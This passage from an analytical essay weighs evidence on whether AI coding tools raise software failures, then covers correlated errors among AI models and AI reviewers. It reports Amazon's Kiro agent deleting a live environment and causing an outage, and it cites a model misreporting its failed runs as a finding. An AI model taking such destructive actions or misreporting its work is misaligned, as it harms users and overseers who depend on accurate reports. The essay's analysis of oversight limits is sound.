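Missing reviews can't explain the larger figure either. If the share of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose by 31.3%, and these were as risky as before, incidents per pull request would have risen by only 31.3% even if unreviewed pull requests had caused every incident. The share may have risen by less, because Faros doesn't make clear whether 31.3% refers to the share or the number of unreviewed pull requests. If it is the number, and total merges rose by 16.2%, the share rose by about 13%.

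### What else changed over two years

AI use grew during the study, so a team's highest-use quarters would usually have come later than its lowest-use ones. Anything else that changed in the meantime could affect the comparison. A growing company has more customers to report bugs and more services that can fail, and it may start recording incidents it used to ignore. If incidents had grown by 2.6% a month for reasons like these, they would have risen by about 58% in 18 months even if AI had no effect.

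A control group would help separate the effect of AI from these trends. In about a fifth of the teams in Faros' data, fewer than half the developers were using AI every week. Faros could have checked whether incidents rose in those teams too, or compared teams that adopted AI at different times, as He and colleagues did in their study of the company that ordered twice the output. Instead it used rank correlation, which shows whether two measures tend to rise together but not whether one causes the other.

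Faros also left out every measure without a statistically significant relationship to AI use, so readers would not see any quality measure that stayed level. Faros has a commercial interest in its diagnosis, too. It sells software for managing AI-assisted engineering, and it argues that companies should give AI tools more information about their code and rules instead of adding reviewers. The data show that bugs and incidents rose, but not whether Faros' remedy would reduce them.

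Even so, the results are worth taking seriously. Bugs per developer rose much faster than pull requests, and monthly incidents rose too. These findings are at least consistent with the weak reading. The claim that each piece of work has become more dangerous is less certain.

### What developers told DORA

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) also found more trouble in production, using a very different method: a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. DORA scored each person's AI adoption on how much they relied on AI, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it to solve problems. It found the link described earlier, between AI use and both higher throughput and higher instability, by comparing people with similar traits and working conditions but different scores.

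The instability measure combined answers to two questions, one about the change fail rate and the other about the share of deployments in the last six months that were unplanned and fixed a bug users had noticed. According to DORA's later report on return on investment, instability had the second-largest association with AI adoption of all the outcomes in the survey, after individual effectiveness.

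The second question could make AI look worse than it is. A team that uses AI to clear a backlog of old bugs and releases each fix as soon as it is ready will make more unplanned deployments, so its instability score will rise even though its users run into fewer bugs.

The adoption score also includes trust in AI, which makes the association harder to interpret. People who trust AI more may check its work less, so part of the association could come from poor checking rather than from AI use itself. If so, a company could keep the tools and change how people check AI's work.

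People may also be poor judges of their own failure rates. About 38% of respondents said that more than 16% of their changes caused trouble, and only 17% put the figure at 4% or less. DX, the company whose survey figures Angel cites, uses 4% as its industry benchmark. Some of this gap could come from people defining failure differently, but it suggests that the survey is better for comparing respondents' failure rates than for measuring them.

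In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2% more instability and 1.5% less throughput. In its 2025 survey, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget it was "no surprise" that throughput improved first, because teams always face pressure to move faster and stability "kind of comes second".

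DORA also tested whether instability does less damage among heavy AI users, and found no sign that it does. Such a pattern would be expected if failures matter less when a team can fix them quickly, as defenders of AI often argue. But teams with more instability still tended to report worse products and more burnout, however much AI they used. The test relied on respondents' opinions of their products, so it can't rule out that quick repairs reduce the harm to customers.

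The survey is now well over a year old, and 61% of respondents had never used an AI agent that worked in the background without direct supervision. DORA's later report on return on investment still takes its evidence on instability from the 2025 survey. It calls the increase "temporary" and treats it as part of the cost of learning to use AI. The later data from Faros and DX don't yet support that prediction.

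### Whether good engineering protects a team

DORA and Faros agree that AI adoption goes with more failures. They disagree about whether well-run teams escape them.

If AI is an "amplifier", as DORA holds, well-run teams should suffer less. DORA recommends practices such as automated testing, good version control and small changes, so that teams find errors before users do. Faros replies that it found the same decline in teams with and without strong engineering practices. It argues that surveys miss this because developers feel productive long before they notice the bugs and incidents that follow.

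The criticism of surveys has some merit, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. But DORA's respondents did report more instability, the problem that Faros says surveys can't capture.

Faros gives no figures for the claim about strong teams, such as how many teams it counted as strong or how much their incidents rose, and it does not say how it chose them. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether the two groups had similar results or whether there were too few strong teams to detect a difference.

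The two positions may also be compatible. Suppose 1% of a strong team's changes fail and 10% of a weak team's do, and AI raises both rates by half. The two teams have declined equally in percentage terms, as Faros says. But the strong team now has 1.5 failures per 100 changes, up from 1, while the weak team has 15, up from 10. In this example, good engineering doesn't stop AI from raising the failure rate, but it limits the strong team's extra failures to a tenth of the weak team's.

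DORA's main claim for good practices is that seven of them, including a clear AI policy and a focus on users, increase the benefit that organisations get from AI. This doesn't show that the practices prevent outages, because a firm could get more benefit from AI and still have more outages. DORA is also less confident about outages than the word "amplifier" suggests. It considers the possibility that even stricter use of established practices "may not be enough", and that teams will have to change or replace them.

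There is little independent evidence to settle this. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that warnings and complexity rose less in projects with written instructions for their AI tools, which fits DORA's view, but the difference could have been due to chance. A better test would be to sort teams by their failure rate before they adopted AI, then count the extra failures in each group afterwards.

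### Failure rates that move both ways

DX has more recent data, from over 500 organisations between April and June 2026. Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* reports that the median number of pull requests per engineer, weighted by complexity, rose by 37% in four quarters. The share of code written by AI rose from 24% to 52% over three quarters, and the average pull request nearly doubled in size over about the same period.

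Under the break-even rule, a company whose output rises by 37% must cut its failure rate by 27% to keep the total number of failures from rising. A company at DX's benchmark failure rate of 4% would have to bring it down to 2.9%.

DX found that the failure rate had become more volatile, with changes of up to about three percentage points in either direction, but did not find that it had risen overall. A company with 37% more output would have 2.4 times as many failures as before if its failure rate rose from 4% to 7%, and about a third as many if the rate fell to 1%.

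This pattern looks more like DORA's amplifier than the general decline Faros describes, because some companies seem to be getting better while others get worse. But chance could produce much of it. A company that makes 50 deployments a quarter and has a true failure rate of 4% should expect two failures, but it has about a 13% chance of none and a 14% chance of four or more. Its measured rate could go from zero to 8% from one quarter to the next even if the quality of its work stayed the same. Larger companies, with thousands of deployments, would have much steadier rates.

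Reock acknowledges that failure rates varied this way before AI but says AI has made the swings larger. DX can no longer test that claim by comparing AI users with non-users, and has dropped the comparison, because more than 90% of developers in its data now use AI.

Two other results suggest that failures could be getting harder to fix. Companies tended to take longer to restore service after a failed deployment, although DX gives no figure for the increase. Developers' confidence that they could change the code without breaking it fell by 6.1%, even though their rating of how easy the code was to understand and modify rose by 3.8%. Reock hypothesizes that failures in AI-written code may be harder to trace when the person who merged it did not fully understand it. Larger pull requests could also make failures harder to trace, since there is more code to search.

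DX sells tools for measuring developers' work, so, like Faros, it benefits when managers worry that they lack good measurements. But its finding on failure rates is less alarming than Faros's.

### Surveys that ask whether AI caused an outage

Some vendors ask companies whether AI-written code has ever caused them an incident. Most respondents said yes in a survey published by Harness, which sells tools for testing and releasing software.

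We learn very little from an answer of yes. Suppose AI writes half of a company's changes and those changes are as safe as the ones people write. If the company has four incidents in a year, there is a 94% chance that an AI-written change caused at least one of them. As AI writes more of the code, nearly every company will eventually be able to answer yes, even if AI makes its software safer. The useful comparison is between AI's share of the incidents and its share of the changes, which respondents would need good records to make.

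### Spotify and the pace of change

Individual outages can show how AI contributes to a failure if the company explains what happened. Even then, "AI caused it" can mean several things. An AI may have written the faulty code or taken the damaging action itself. It may also have added so much work that ordinary mistakes became more frequent or the usual checks failed.

Spotify attributes its recent problems to the added work. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), AI helped the company more than double the number of changes it merges each month, and it then reviewed its quality controls. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer, Spotify's head of technology, says that four pressures had tested the company's reliability at once. Singer attributes the difficulty to the pace of change inside and outside the company, and says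 that "AI slop", meaning poor work generated by AI, was not one of the four pressures.

AI may still have contributed to the failures under that explanation. On the proportional reading, failures double when the number of changes doubles, even without any slop, and here a senior manager at a large company describes the conditions for that. Spotify runs nearly 3,000 interdependent services, so a fault in one can also reach users through many others.

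In response, the company changed how it tests and monitors its software and increased its capacity to undo bad releases. Better testing raises d in the formula for escaped errors, and faster reversals reduce the harm from the errors that escape.

In July 2026, Spotify published an incident report on two months of reliability problems that had affected podcast creators. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes one publisher affected by repeated outages. After the first, Spotify promised to communicate better with creators, but the publisher saw no improvement during the second and considered withdrawing video episodes from Spotify. A customer in that position can't tell whether AI contributed to the outages.

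### Amazon and the meaning of user error

The dispute at Amazon is about an action by its coding agent, Kiro. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had let Kiro change a live system in December 2025, and that the agent chose to delete the system's environment and rebuild it. A 13-hour outage followed, affecting a tool that customers in part of China used to track their spending.

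Amazon replied that the cause was user error. An engineer had broader permissions than intended, and the company argued that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or with a person typing the commands.

Both accounts can be true. The agent made a bad choice, and the permissions allowed that choice to take effect. If a trainee had deleted the system, an investigator would probably blame the trainee's decision and ask why a trainee had permission to do it. Amazon's answer explains why the error took effect, but not why the agent made it. It is also a reason to give agents fewer permissions than experienced engineers, who would usually hesitate before deleting something customers were using.

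The argument resumed in March, after failures on Amazon's shopping site. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing listed changes made with the help of generative AI among the factors behind a run of incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. Amazon has an obvious interest in this answer because it sells AI coding tools, but it also has records that its critics lack.

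### Outages that ordinary automation can cause

It is risky to blame AI for an outage just because it happened after a company adopted AI. For example, Amazon publicly attributed a much larger AWS failure in October 2025 to automated software that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on.

One program drew up plans that listed which addresses customers' software should use, and several copies of a second program applied them. While one copy, running unusually late, worked through an old plan, another applied a newer plan and then began deleting outdated ones. The late copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one, and the clean-up then deleted that old plan while it was in use. The service's main address in northern Virginia now pointed nowhere, and the automation could not repair it.

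A race condition, a mistake programmers have made for decades, made DynamoDB unreachable for nearly three hours. Other AWS services took much of the day to recover, and the outage disrupted websites and apps around the world.

Amazon's explanation doesn't involve generative AI. But a study that compared outage counts before and after companies adopted AI would include this one in the later count, along with the failures of every business that depended on DynamoDB. A single fault this large could raise many companies' incident counts at once, and those increases would look like independent evidence that AI had made software less reliable.

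The same uncertainty applies to outages in November 2026, after which Microsoft denied that AI agents had played a role. Even if the denial is correct, AI could have contributed in other ways. The failures could have begun with AI-written code, or with a human mistake that a reviewer missed because there were too many changes to read. To rule those out, a company would have to identify the change that triggered the outage and disclose who or what wrote it and how carefully anyone checked it.

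## When many workers rely on the same model

The DynamoDB failure disrupted many companies at once because they all depended on one service. People who use the same AI model also share a dependency. If the model handles some kind of task badly, everyone who gives it that task may make the same mistake in the same week. The formula for escaped errors doesn't capture this risk because it gives only an average. Two firms can have the same average even if one has a few errors at a steady rate and the other has almost none for months, then far more than it can handle.

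### The same average, with much worse months

Suppose a firm handles n cases a month and gets each one wrong with probability p. Its errors are correlated if a mistake in one case makes a mistake in another more likely. Let ρ be the correlation between any two cases, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always go wrong together. Then:

**expected errors = n × p**

**variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]**

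The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far a month's count typically is from the average. The average doesn't depend on ρ.

With 10,000 cases a month and an error rate of 1%, the firm expects 100 errors a month. If the errors are unrelated, the standard deviation is about 10, and nearly every month has between 70 and 130 errors. If the correlation ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 315. The increase is large because 10,000 cases form about 50 million pairs, and each pair adds a little to the variance. Even a correlation of 0.001 would raise the standard deviation to 33.

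A monthly error count can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 315 around an average of 100 must come from many quiet months and a few very bad ones. For example, a firm with no errors for eleven months and 1,200 in the twelfth would have a correlation between errors of about 0.11. Staff who can repair 130 errors a month would almost always cope if errors were unrelated. In this firm, they would have nothing to repair for eleven months, then about nine times as many errors as they could manage. Someone planning for the worst month should therefore estimate how many cases a single fault could affect before anybody stopped it, because adding a margin to the average isn't enough.

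A trial period may not reveal the problem. If each month has an independent one-in-12 chance of being bad, a firm that tests the model for six months has a 59% chance of seeing no errors.

Correlation also matters because the break-even rule covers only the expected number of errors, not how much that number varies. A team that doubles its output to 20,000 cases and halves its error rate to 0.5% still expects 100 errors a month. But if its workers used to make unrelated errors and it now relies on a model whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the standard deviation of the monthly count rises from 10 to about 446.

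The value of 0.1 is only an assumption. The correlation should be higher for a fixed rule, such as Robodebt's income averaging, than for a model whose mistakes vary from case to case. Shared instructions can also raise it, as *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found by accident. The study had 15 small models roughly estimate quantities, and some models received different versions of the prompt in different runs. When copies of one model received the same version, their errors had a correlation of up to 0.65, which fell to almost zero once the analysis controlled for the run. If a team gives all its agents the same standing instructions, one badly worded line could correlate their errors in a similar way.

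### Whether different models make different mistakes

A firm could try to reduce the risk by dividing its work among several models, but this helps only to the extent that the models fail on different tasks.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

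Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. The researchers' regression implies that two Helm models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong.

These comparisons probably overstate how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by estimating chance agreement from other models' answers to the same question. Faulty answer keys would also make models look more alike, especially accurate ones, because every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake.

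Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, addressed a different difficulty. Two unrelated models that each get 90% of questions right will both be right on 81% of them, so they will agree often without resembling each other. The researchers' measure of similarity, CAPA, corrects for this:

**CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

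A CAPA score of 0 means that two models agree only as often as expected from their accuracy. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. On this measure, too, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

The models in both studies are now old, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer ones. It tested leading models as judges that choose the better of two answers. Errors by judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. The variance formula implies that k judges with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent judges. The six leading judges in the study had an average correlation of 0.44, so they were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges.

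The correlation between leading models and open-weight ones, whose files anyone can download, was only 0.07. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) also found less overlap between models of different kinds. Language models that sorted documents into categories got the same documents wrong far more often than chance would explain, but RoBERTa, an older type of model, shared only about a quarter of its combined errors with them.

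Other recent results vary widely. In the study of rough estimates, different models' errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme values. Models from the same family were no more alike than others. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, its two best performers, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. The study used only 62 questions, so the true figure for Claude and Gemini could plausibly be as high as 0.36. Still, this result counts against the idea that better models always fail alike.

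These figures compare different models on the same question, so they cannot serve as ρ in the monthly formula, which concerns one model on different cases. They do suggest how much a firm could gain from using more than one model. If the firm in the example split its 10,000 cases between two models whose bad months were unrelated, the standard deviation would fall from 315 to 223. If the correlation between their bad months were 0.42, it would fall only to about 265.

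### How a more accurate tool can lead to worse decisions

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves, for a simple model of hiring, that sharing an algorithm can even lower the average quality of decisions. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

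The proof assumes that when two equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list is better on average than the second name on that list. It also assumes that a firm that chooses second does better if its rival used a less accurate list. Under these conditions, however good the firms' own judgement is, there is a more accurate algorithm that both would rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people overall if neither did.

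In an invented example, three people apply and only one is any good. Each firm's own ranking puts that person first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. The algorithm puts them first 56% of the time, second 22% and third 22%. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 40.6% | 38.8% |
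| Firm uses the algorithm | 44.8% | 39.0% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whether or not its rival uses it, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 39.0% chance, compared with 40.6% if neither had adopted it. When the algorithm ranks the wrong person first, the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the same flawed list. An independent ranking would have given the good candidate another chance.

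The loss disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In this example, the firms lose out only if it ranks the right person first between about 56% and 62.5% of the time. The theorem shows that a harmful range exists but doesn't show whether real tools fall within it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) worked out how much a related hiring market could lose and concluded that shared advice did not seem "to pose a grave risk to the overall welfare" there.

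Kim and colleagues tested the theory in simulations with real CVs and job descriptions. Among the simulated markets that used AI, firms hired worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They hired best when each used a recent model from one of five companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

The effect on applicants depended on the measure. If 20 firms each interview a quarter of the applicants at random, fewer than 1% of applicants get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank people for the same job, about 20% got no interview. But when each firm could hire only one person, those who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers.

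A second code reviewer is in a similar position to the second firm, although reviewers don't compete for candidates. If both reviewers look for the same things, the second will find little that the first missed.

### When the reviewer shares the author's blind spots

Suppose a coding agent checks its own work and finds 80% of its errors, and a reviewer who would also find 80% then reads the result. If what they miss is unrelated, 4% of errors get past both (20% of 20%). If the correlation between their misses is c, and they miss shares m₁ and m₂, the share that gets past both is:

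**m₁ × m₂ + c × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]**

The table applies this to 1,000 errors, of which the agent's own check leaves 200.

| Reviewer | Share caught alone | Correlation with the agent's check | Errors missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the agent | 80% | 0 | 40 |
| Leading model from another company | 80% | 0.42 | 107 |
| Weaker model of a different kind | 70% | 0.07 | 73 |
| Person | 60% | 0.17 | 113 |
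| Model with exactly the same blind spots | 80% | 1 | 200 |

With a correlation of 0.42, the share of errors caught drops from 96% to 89%, so nearly three times as many are missed. The weaker model is a better second check than the stronger one, and a person who catches only 60% of errors when working alone is almost as good a second check as the leading model. A team that chooses a reviewer only by its score may therefore make a poor choice.

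The shares caught are invented, but the partial correlations are based on measurements. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* provides the correlations for the two models, though it tested judges on choosing better answers rather than finding bugs. The figure of 0.17 follows from the results of Yang and colleagues, whose best agent did only somewhat better on bugs that human reviewers had caught than on those they had missed. This suggests that people and AI reviewers miss fairly different bugs, although people wrote much of the code in that study.

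Direct evidence on AI judges supports this. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Similar models also tended to be more accurate, but after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, though the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). According to Kim and colleagues, this can happen because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself.

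The same could happen with mistakes in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer that misread the failures in the same way might approve that report.

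Studies disagree on whether models also favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges ranked their own medical answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that of 20 models, eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three did neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own output down the most.

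*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much apparent self-preference is uncertainty, because a judge that can't solve a problem also can't tell which answer is right. When the study compared how judges treated their own answers with how they treated answers from equally capable models, self-preference fell by almost 99% on a set of mathematics problems but remained strong on a general knowledge test. A team needs to know which explanation applies, because a different reviewer of equal ability would help with self-preference but not with uncertainty.

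Shared mistakes can also weaken formal verification. A team that doesn't trust an AI-written specification might ask for a second and accept both if they match. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) found that when both specifications were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time on one set of programming problems and 10% on another. Writing the two in different formal languages reduced these figures to 22% and 6%. Matching specifications are therefore useful evidence, but a checker that relies on them can still approve the wrong program.

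### Shared errors may be easier to repair

The main reply to these worries is that one remedy can fix many errors if they share a cause, as when Waymo updates its whole fleet. Suppose a firm makes 100 unrelated errors a month and each takes two hours to find and repair, for a total of 2,400 hours a year. Another firm makes 1,200 errors in a single month, all from one cause. If finding the cause takes 40 hours and correcting each error takes five minutes, the second firm needs 140 hours.

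The second firm's errors are also easier to notice, since 1,200 similar complaints attract attention. But the saving depends on being able to identify the affected cases and undo the harm. The firm can do both when 1,200 invoices have the same wrong label. Mistakes that take a different form in each program have to be found one by one, and a missed diagnosis may be discovered too late to help the patient.

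Shared errors can also be harder to notice before they do harm. People often ask two models the same question and treat disagreement as a warning. But when two Helm models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, and comparing them in those cases would have given no warning.

### People make mistakes together too

Colleagues have often learned from the same textbooks, follow the same instructions and work to the same deadline, so a fair comparison with AI should not assume that their errors are unrelated. Even a correlation of 0.01 between human errors would raise the standard deviation in the opening example to 100, ten times the figure for unrelated errors.

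*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites older research that puts the usual range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for judges, the three models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 for three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2.

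The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the people were not answering the same 568 questions, and some questions produce correlated errors no matter who answers them. For example, if two people each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors will be identical even though neither made a mistake. The human range also comes from members of a crowd, who may have less in common than colleagues with the same training.

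These figures are little help in estimating ρ for a firm's human staff, which depends on how often many of them make mistakes in the same month. Even if colleagues make mistakes together as much as copies of a model do, their shared habits are usually limited to one firm or profession. Thousands of firms in different industries can use the same model, so a faulty update could affect all of them at once, including the suppliers and competitors that customers would normally turn to when one firm fails.
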